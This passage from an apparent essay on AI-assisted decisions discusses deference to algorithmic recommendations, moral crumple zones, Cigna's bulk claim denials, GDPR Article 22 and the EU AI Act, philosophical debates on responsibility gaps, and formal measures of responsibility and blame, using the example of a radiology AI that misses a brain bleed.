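Suppose overriding the system doubles the penalty for either mistake, so that Δ_I is 1 and Δ_II is 9. If the system outputs "no bleed", the threshold for reporting a bleed rises from 10% to 2/11, about 18%. A radiologist who sees the faint spot and puts the chance of a bleed at 15% will therefore sign "no bleed". For the patient and the hospital, that report has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for reporting a possible bleed. If the system outputs "bleed", the threshold falls to 1/19, about 5%. A radiologist who puts the chance of a bleed at only 7% will then report one, and the patient may go without a useful drug.

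The radiologist in this example judges the risk correctly both times, but has more to lose by acting on that judgement when it goes against a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two reasons. Institutions may audit or criticise people who depart from a recommendation, and people may feel a loss more keenly when they compare it with what the algorithm recommended. One remedy is to issue recommendations less often if people are reluctant to override them. Another is to give none when the algorithm is least certain. Withholding advice discards information but leaves people free to use what they know. However, they may misinterpret the lack of a recommendation, as clinicians who were new to AI did in the selective prediction experiment.

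Kentucky provided a test of the central idea. When judges there set bail, a court officer could tell them over the phone whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law kept the same checklist but recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

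The recommendation appears to have influenced judges who already knew the rating, which suggests that it did more than give them information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, as the comparison group. Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the rating, because the law also required them to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendation itself among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of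 minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose low risk must have been obvious already.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the judges' exposure to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the legislature's advice. Going against advice increases that exposure, and she quotes a school therapist's reaction to overruling a high-risk rating: "and you're just going to let them go?" The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because overriding it took a little effort, or because they respected a new statute. The reason matters to a hospital because no longer requiring a written reason for an override would remove the effort but leave the fear of blame.

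Judges' decisions around elections are separate evidence that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed.

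Recommendations do not always have large effects. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the advice. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a judge's first bail decision is only one influence on how many people are in jail.

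Following advice more often doesn't necessarily make predictions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Reluctance to override an algorithm wastes a person's knowledge only if the algorithm lacks that knowledge. A hospital would have to measure whether its own radiologists have such knowledge, since a radiologist looking at the images is in a very different position from a judge on the phone.

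### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a human operator who had little control over a complex automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots at the controls had spent most of their careers monitoring Airbus systems rather than flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The plane tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning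 started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The French investigators described several causes, including training and the way the plane's systems gave feedback, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish also points to an American aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot flies it for most of the journey and designers and managers have acquired much of the control.

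In May 2026, a Paris appeals court took a different view from the headlines. It convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined them €225,000 each, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and both said they would appeal the conviction. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, so a reversal 17 years after the crash does not contradict her.

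Operators do not always get such a reversal. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while that software was running. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, as Reuters reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

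A radiologist has more control than any of these operators. The images are on the screen, there is no imminent crash to prevent, and the radiologist can do the whole job without the AI output. A radiologist who had time to study the man's scan and accepted "no bleed" without looking cannot plausibly claim to be a crumple zone. The term fits better if the hospital allows only seconds for each negative scan and criticises anyone whose overrides turn out to be wrong. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and seldom to the system's designers.

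### Signing denials in bulk

Health insurance provides an extreme example of humans signing off on decisions with little review. The American insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether certain claims meet its requirements. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that company doctors then rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* repeats the resulting lawsuit's central figures of more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 and an average of 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time for each. That is about 100 hours of medical review in total, compared with 25,000 hours if doctors had spent five minutes on each claim.

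Cigna disputes this account. In a statement published by InsuranceNewsNet in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it called PxDx a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and said that neither AI nor an algorithm powers it. The value of a doctor's signature on a denial depends on whether the doctor had considered the claim, much more than on whether PxDx counts as AI.

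When a model advises and a human signs, mistakes may never come to light. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, and that Cigna knew this. If so, a doctor who signed a thousand wrong denials could expect about two appeals.

A doctor with enough time can catch such errors. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed case files for Cigna for nearly 15 years. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Her managers tracked how many minutes each review took, and she says they told her to work faster or risk being fired.

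The PxDx lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is still at an early stage in federal court in California. On 31 March 2025 the judge found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue on some counts. He allowed claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in policyholders' interests. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

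By August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent a class of policyholders, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. It had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that a separate suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has survived a major challenge.

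The California plaintiffs are suing the company rather than the doctors who signed. An insurer may therefore put itself at legal risk if it promises a doctor's judgement but leaves the doctor no time to exercise it.

### Who decided, in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having a person approve whatever the computer produces, but a signature does not by itself determine whether the rule applies, and neither does having a separate company make the decision.

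The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its method, but refused to say how it had weighted her data, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

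The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that otherwise the bank might have a duty to explain the score without having the information to do so, while the agency would have the information but no duty to share it. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

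The ruling doesn't make every AI output a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved, and it didn't address radiologists. But under its reasoning, what the signer does with the output matters. A radiologist who accepts nearly every output, including many that an independent reading would have contradicted, is more like the bank than one who examines the images and sometimes disagrees. And if the radiologist can't explain how the system reached "no bleed", the developer has to provide that explanation.

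The EU's AI Act requires real human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals and banks, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that named a radiologist as overseer but left no time for the work would struggle to show that it had provided that support.

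None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. For systems that are high-risk under product-safety law, which would normally include software that reads head scans, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

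### Whether to keep the signature

Many policies allow a government to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it or makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that these policies work. He argues that legislators have assumed human oversight protects the public without examining whether people can do the job. If they can't, he says, the requirement makes matters worse, because it reassures everyone and reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its faults. He proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

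The evidence from bail and insurance supports much of this. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made things worse when they intervened, and according to the plaintiffs, the Cigna doctors hardly intervened. Both groups would have satisfied a rule that required only a signature.

There is still a good argument for the signature. The signer may know something that the model doesn't, as Day did when she saw that the patient was the baby. In the experiments where people were better than the AI, giving them the final say produced better results than either achieved alone. A signature also identifies someone who can explain the prediction to a patient or an inquiry. A professional who has to sign has a reason to insist on enough time, although Day's experience suggests that this is weak protection when the employer sets the pace.

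These benefits depend on whether the signer can and does change the result, and a hospital can test this. It could take old scans with confirmed bleeds that the AI system missed, mix them into a radiologist's practice list at the usual pace, and show the wrong output "no bleed" with each. To measure how much protection the signature gives, the hospital would compare the number of bleeds the radiologist finds with the number found on similar scans without any output. If the radiologist misses most of them with the output and few without it, the hospital should change how it presents the advice before blaming the radiologist for following it.

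## Whether anyone is to blame when a model is wrong

Suppose the developer tested the AI system carefully, the hospital checked it on its own scans, and the radiologist had enough time and used it. The bleed could still go unreported, and the man would still be disabled. Some philosophers argue that nobody may be to blame when a system has learned its behaviour from data, although most people would feel that somebody must be.

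### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines, which is to hold whoever had control responsible. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, a man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

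Matthias argues that learning systems don't fit this rule. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its developer can find out how it behaves only by testing it on examples. Some systems also go on learning in use, and then even the tests go out of date. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a system will do in a particular case. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. Stated generally, the argument runs as follows:

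1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that the harm might follow.
2. When a learning system makes a mistake, its developers, owners and users may all lack enough control or enough knowledge.
3. The system itself cannot be to blame.
4. So, for some harms that learning systems cause, nobody is to blame.

Philosophers call the two requirements in the first premise the control condition and the epistemic condition. Matthias says only that the person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. The words "should have known" follow Goetze (2022), who points out in *Mind the Gap* that people can be to blame for their ignorance.

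Sparrow concludes that nobody should use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must change its moral practice and laws instead.

### Where the gap would be

How well the argument fits the missed bleed depends on how the hospital divided the work. If a deferring system handled the scan itself, the radiologist never saw it and had neither control nor knowledge. The stroke physician knew only the result. The developer knew that the system would miss some bleeds, but not that it would miss this one.

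In the original example, however, the radiologist saw the images and could have overruled the AI. Matthias considers this arrangement when he discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, but he dismisses it in a footnote. The program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and he thought nobody would need it if an expert were available. But many hospitals that have radiologists use such programs.

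Sparrow recognizes that a human who makes the final decision may still depend on a machine. He describes a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible for hitting the wrong target if the icons were wrong. The stroke physician is in much the same position, since he or she acts on a report. The radiologist has the images as well as the AI output, so he or she has a better chance of noticing the error.

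Even so, the radiologist may not be to blame. A five-millimetre bleed is easy to miss, and the first readers in Stockholm missed some bleeds without any AI. If a competent radiologist could have missed this one, the case is an ordinary accident, with or without the AI system. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, therefore counts a case as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy is why nobody is responsible. He also discusses a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap depends on whether a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

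Himmelreich's question suggests a better example of a gap. Suppose a deferring system keeps a scan with a bleed so large that any radiologist would have seen it, and returns "no bleed". A radiologist who reported that would be to blame. If machines are never to blame, the system isn't, and the people who built and deployed it may all have been careful. Königs objects that the comparison with a human is vague because it depends on the circumstances we imagine the human in. A radiologist who had just fallen ill at the screen, for example, might not be responsible even for missing a large bleed. Specifying a competent radiologist in normal working conditions answers most of this objection.

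### Blame for an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to steer but is still to blame for the crash, because they chose earlier to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. When nobody seems to have had enough control to be blamed, they look for an earlier time when somebody did.

Königs describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can't predict or control and makes no effort to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame. In the same way, a developer who never tested a system on small, deep bleeds can't excuse the omission by saying that neural networks are unpredictable, because unpredictability is a reason to test more. If the developer had warned the hospital about such bleeds, responsibility would, in Sparrow's view, pass to whoever chose to use the system anyway.

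Königs turns this into a dilemma for people who believe in responsibility gaps. If a system's autonomy excused even careless people, gaps would be common, but that is very hard to believe. If it excuses only people who took proper care, believers have to say when it excuses them, and he thinks they haven't.

With more detail, the example of the large bleed can answer Matthias's challenge. Suppose the developer tested the system on many thousands of scans, the hospital repeated the tests, and the system made fewer errors than the radiologists. It then fails on one scan because of an odd combination of features that nobody had a reason to test. Matthias would add that good overall figures don't settle who is responsible, since they can't rule out a particular error. But the people who chose the system knew from those figures that it would sometimes miss a bleed, and they can explain why they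 accepted the risk. If the choice was a good one, they are responsible for it but not to blame. This still leaves a gap in responsibility, though a much smaller one than Matthias described.

Whether a developer is to blame for a model's error can depend on when ignorance is an excuse, and Goetze sets out two views on this unsettled question. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for what they didn't know only if their ignorance resulted from something they did knowing it was wrong. George Sher holds that they can be to blame without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if the ignorance came from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. A developer who never thought of testing a model on small, deep bleeds is probably blameless on Zimmerman's view and may well be to blame on Sher's. Blame is even harder to settle when the technology is new, because the profession may not yet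 have agreed how much testing is enough.

Sparrow considers a form of tracing for weapons. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, as it would be to blame parents for what their grown children do. But he also says the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery. A program that sorts head scans into "bleed" and "no bleed" has no aims of its own either, so his argument does not excuse the hospital.

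### Humans as supervisors

Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, treats a self-driving car and the people who oversee it as collaborators, with the people in charge, rather than as a machine acting alone. The car acts in a limited sense, because it pursues a goal and adjusts to its surroundings, but people set the goal, watch over the car and can stop or change it. Nyholm therefore looks for responsibility among those who direct and supervise the car.

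This reply depends on how well people can supervise the machine. Matthias points out that they can't supervise one that is too fast for them or has information they lack. A radiologist can supervise an AI's output on a single scan by examining the images. Nobody does this when a deferring system decides a scan itself, but the hospital can check a sample of those scans every month and withdraw the system if it misses too many bleeds. As the supervisor, the hospital is then to blame for a pattern of errors it should have noticed, but not for the first error of a new kind.

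### Answering without being at fault

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. People hold one another responsible in many ways, such as asking for reasons, expecting an apology or insisting that something change, and they can adapt these habits to new technology. A defender of the gap can agree and still point out that, even if the developer explains the error and repairs the system, it doesn't follow that anyone deserves blame for it.

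Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that what matters is the explanation. On his account, people must answer for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would show the parents further disrespect if he dismissed the death as bad luck. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

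Kiener concludes that there is too much responsibility rather than too little, because so many people help to build and run an AI system. The radiologist, the hospital's managers and the developer's engineers and testers may all owe the man an answer. In practice nobody can question all of them, and picking out a few arbitrarily would be unfair.

Kiener also thinks that once people answer properly, there is no need to blame them unless their answers reveal a fault. The patient might disagree, because he could hear many honest explanations and learn that nobody did anything wrong, as the gap argument implies. Kiener replies by asking what blame would add at that point, which is a fair question. If the patient knows what happened and the hospital has changed its practice, blame can't make the next patient any safer.

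Goetze also grants that nobody may be to blame. He compares developers to parents whose young child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin. The parents didn't do it, but they should apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up. He calls this vicarious responsibility and explains it by "moral entanglement", meaning it is unclear where the parents' agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are entangled with a system in the same way, since they choose the training data and judge when training is complete. After a missed bleed, they should help the patient understand what happened, try to make amends and correct the system.

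Goetze's conclusion is more convincing than his explanation. He holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to the person's identity. An engineer who cared little about the job would then owe the patient less than a devoted colleague who did the same work, and the patient seems to have little reason to accept that. Kiener avoids this problem by basing the duty on the person's part in the harm and the obligations of the role.

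### Whether the model itself could be to blame

Some people would close the gap by blaming the machine. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that people are already inclined to see autonomous weapons as responsible, and that a system trained by reward and penalty may be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze compares blaming a computer to the Persian king Xerxes whipping the sea for bad weather. He replies that a penalty in training changes behaviour, as it does with a badly raised dog, but blaming someone means treating them as a member of the moral community who could have understood why the act was wrong.

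Sparrow's reason is different. He argues that holding someone morally responsible means seeing them as a fitting target for punishment or reward, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow doubts that it would suffer in a way that a victim's family could take seriously. If it did, it would be a moral person, and an army would have to care about losing its robots as much as its soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots instead.

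This depends on a particular view of punishment. Someone who thinks blame is mainly a way to communicate criticism would instead ask whether the system can understand the criticism and respond to it. Goetze wrote in 2022 that autonomous systems are not sensitive to moral reasons. That claim needs more defence now that language models can discuss moral criticism of their answers and revise them, although people still dispute whether the models understand what they are discussing. A program that only classifies head scans can't do this, because it receives no criticism and has no concept of the patient or the drug.

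In any case, blaming the model wouldn't excuse anyone else. A senior doctor who lets an untrained junior read stroke scans alone is to blame when the junior misses a bleed, whether or not the junior is also to blame. So Sparrow is wrong, even about people, to assume that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.

### Wanting someone to punish

Even if nobody is to blame, the victim may want somebody to suffer. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, argues that as robots cause more harm, people will increasingly want retribution when there is no fitting target. According to Königs, Danaher fears that this would damage people's trust in the legal system. They might also try to punish the wrong person. The radiologist is easy to find, because his or her name is on the report, and so is likely to become a moral crumple zone.

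Königs sees no reason to cater to a desire for retribution. He adds that a gap wouldn't encourage carelessness, because careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. Sparrow says that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. Königs replies that the most powerful way to respect civilians is to do everything possible to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. By the same reasoning, a hospital respects its patients more by using the reader that misses the fewest bleeds than by using one they could blame. This is a good argument for choosing the more accurate system, but the hospital still owes the man whose bleed that system missed the kind of answer that Kiener describes.

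Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic, because something important is lost whatever a person does. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it faces such a choice and may be troubled by it for years. Handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for it. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, argue that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person, which is one reason, though not a decisive one, to welcome a gap.

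Neither argument helps much with the missed bleed. The radiologist faces no tragic choice in deciding whether a scan shows a bleed, because that question has a right answer. The closest thing to a tragic choice is weighing missed bleeds against false alarms when setting the system's penalties or threshold. Using a machine doesn't remove that choice, and may only pass it to someone the patient never meets.

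### Too many hands

Sometimes nobody is to blame because so many people were involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a government's decision, it can be hard to find even one who is responsible for the result. Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, a missing hardware safeguard and poor testing all contributed, and they were not the work of one person. An inquiry in such cases finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions" (Nissenbaum, quoted in Goetze).

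The missed bleed could have a similar history. Perhaps the developer's training data contained rather few small bleeds, and a manager kept the night staff at the lowest acceptable number. A technician set the worklist so that scans without a flag came last. The radiologist gave this scan slightly less time than usual, and the physician thought of asking for a second opinion but didn't. Each of them could have done a little better, but none did badly enough to deserve blame for the man's disability. The hospital could be to blame even if none of its staff is, but only if groups can be responsible in their own right.

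This could happen without a system that learns, even with a printed checklist. But the gap that Matthias describes can arise with only one person, and Königs has his engineer design, build and operate the vehicle alone to keep the two problems apart. An investigator can separate them by asking whether anyone would have been to blame if the system had been fully predictable. If not, the cause is the number of people involved.

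The distinction matters because the remedies are different. A hospital can reduce the problem of many hands by deciding in advance who must check what, so that a failure to check is clearly one person's fault. This doesn't help with errors nobody could have foreseen, for which the hospital must test the system more widely or use it on fewer kinds of scans.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for the design and use of a system, meant to prevent responsibility gaps. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use to understand what the system can do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold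 them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve every output.

A system can fail the tracking condition by applying the same threshold to every patient. Missing a bleed is more dangerous for a patient about to receive a clot-dissolving drug than for most others. Any stroke physician would recognise this reason, but a single threshold doesn't account for it. The tracing condition fails if the radiologist on call has the authority to overrule the system but has never learned that it misses small, deep bleeds, and nobody else who knows this accepts responsibility for it.

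A system can meet both conditions and still miss a bleed through nobody's fault, although somebody should then be able to explain the miss. "At least one person" is a low standard, because a hospital might meet it by training a single radiologist and leaving that person to answer for everyone else.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) accept that "black box" AI, whose reasoning people can't follow, creates responsibility gaps in healthcare, and that these gaps cause serious moral problems if nobody addresses them. They propose that those involved, such as clinicians and developers, voluntarily take some moral responsibility, even for things they are not strictly to blame for. They argue that using such systems in healthcare is permissible if people do this.

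It isn't obvious that people can become responsible by saying they are. Kiener's earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, is about this question. The main objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. In *AI and Responsibility*, he replies that it doesn't have to, because the developer and the radiologist already had to answer for the harm. If one of them volunteers, the patient can turn to that person without singling anyone out unfairly.

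In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes three meanings of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A blameless radiologist cannot truthfully accept fault, but can sincerely promise to explain the error to the patient and then do so.

For the missed bleed, the two proposals would ask roughly the following.

| Party | To keep meaningful human control | To take responsibility voluntarily |
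|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Learn which bleeds the system tends to miss and be ready to overrule it | Explain the miss to the patient and report it, even if blameless |
| Hospital | Decide which scans the system may read, and give a trained person the time and authority to oversee it | Promise in advance to investigate serious errors and support the patient, whoever was at fault |
| Developer | Design the system around the clinical risks and disclose its known weaknesses | Promise to help explain and correct errors, including ones it could not have foreseen |

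The voluntary proposal depends heavily on who volunteers. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. In a hospital, that person would be the medical director or the head of the software company rather than the radiologist on call. A junior radiologist whose employer expects such a promise isn't really volunteering, and can't change the system. The developer can change it, but may be reluctant to make an open-ended promise about errors nobody has seen yet. The hospital could require that promise in the purchase contract. The developer would then no longer be acting voluntarily, but the patient would have more reason to expect it to keep the promise.

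## Measuring each party's share of responsibility

After an error, an insurer or a court may need to measure how much each party contributed in order to decide who pays. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several formulas for this, while juries assign percentages without a formula. The results can differ widely even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Two patients under the same hospital rule help explain why. Suppose the AI system and the radiologist now read every head scan separately, and a flag from either is enough for the stroke physician to treat the patient for a bleed. The 68-year-old man receives the clot-dissolving drug only because both readers miss his bleed. The next patient, a woman, has no bleed, but both readers mistake a calcium deposit for one, and she receives treatment she doesn't need.

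### How close a party was to changing the outcome

A person is pivotal if a different choice by that person alone would have changed the group's outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a scale. If a party is a cause of an outcome, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make that party pivotal. A party that is not a cause has degree 0.

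Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so each has degree 1. The five who voted the other way have degree 0.

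In the man's case, a flag from either reader would have stopped the drug, so each reader is pivotal and has degree 1. In the woman's case, either reader's flag alone would have led to the treatment. Each reader becomes pivotal only if the other's result is changed to "no bleed", so each has degree 1/2.

The degrees add up to 2 for the man, 1 for the woman and 11/6 for the unanimous election, so they are not shares of a total. Counting more parties also does not lower the degrees of the others. The physician who ordered the drug for the man also has degree 1, and including the physician leaves the readers' degrees unchanged.

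Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. A hospital could apply it to the bleeds it catches. If the model and the radiologist both flag a real bleed, each has degree of responsibility 1/2 for finding it, and it would have been found even if one of them had missed it. If only the radiologist flags it, the radiologist has degree 1, and finding it depended on the radiologist alone. The hospital could list scans of the second kind to see where it is likely to miss a bleed next.

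The number depends on how one describes the case, though. Suppose the AI system's flag arrives first and the physician starts treating the woman before the radiologist reports. The radiologist's flag then caused nothing and has degree 0. The AI system's flag has degree 1/2 if the only way to make it pivotal is to imagine the radiologist not flagging the scan. It has degree 1 if we may imagine that the AI system returned "no bleed", the radiologist flagged the scan, and the physician ignored the radiologist. That possibility seems unreasonable because it would break the hospital's rule. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with two children throwing rocks at a bottle, and they let whoever applies their definition rule out unreasonable possibilities in advance.

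The measure also takes little account of how much influence a party had. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them, while another controls a single vote. The voter with a single vote still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because that vote would be decisive if the other voter split theirs evenly. Someone who decides an election alone has degree 1, and so does each of the 100 people on the winning side of a 100–99 vote. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

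### Taking account of what the party knew

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore separately define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility over all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

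Suppose the radiologist notices the faint spot on the man's scan, puts the chance of a bleed at 15%, and signs "no bleed" anyway. Assume the drug will do harm if there is a bleed. If the radiologist were the only reader, the degree of blame would be 0.15. But under the hospital's rule, harm follows only if the AI system also misses the bleed. If the radiologist thinks the system misses one such bleed in five, the degree of blame is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. The radiologist's blame is four fifths lower because of this confidence in the system, but the degree of responsibility is still 1 if both miss the bleed.

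A radiologist who felt certain that there was no bleed would have degree of blame 0, however careless the reading. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow blame to be calculated from the beliefs the person should have had instead. Their example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given his own beliefs, but high given what he would have known if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula does not determine which set of beliefs to use, and Chockler and Halpern expect lawyers to argue about it.

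One can also average over what people know after the event, which can give a figure for damages. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbours' risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. One neighbour catches a cold that costs him $300. Nobody can tell whether the spray caused it, but the spray accounts for one in three such colds, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damages are $100. The same reasoning would apply to the man if some patients with his kind of bleed became disabled even without the drug.

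### Dividing a fixed total

An insurer dividing one bill among several parties needs shares that add up to the whole. The Shapley value gives such shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. If the parties corrected their mistakes one at a time, each could be assigned the harm that its own correction removed. That amount depends on the order of the corrections, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

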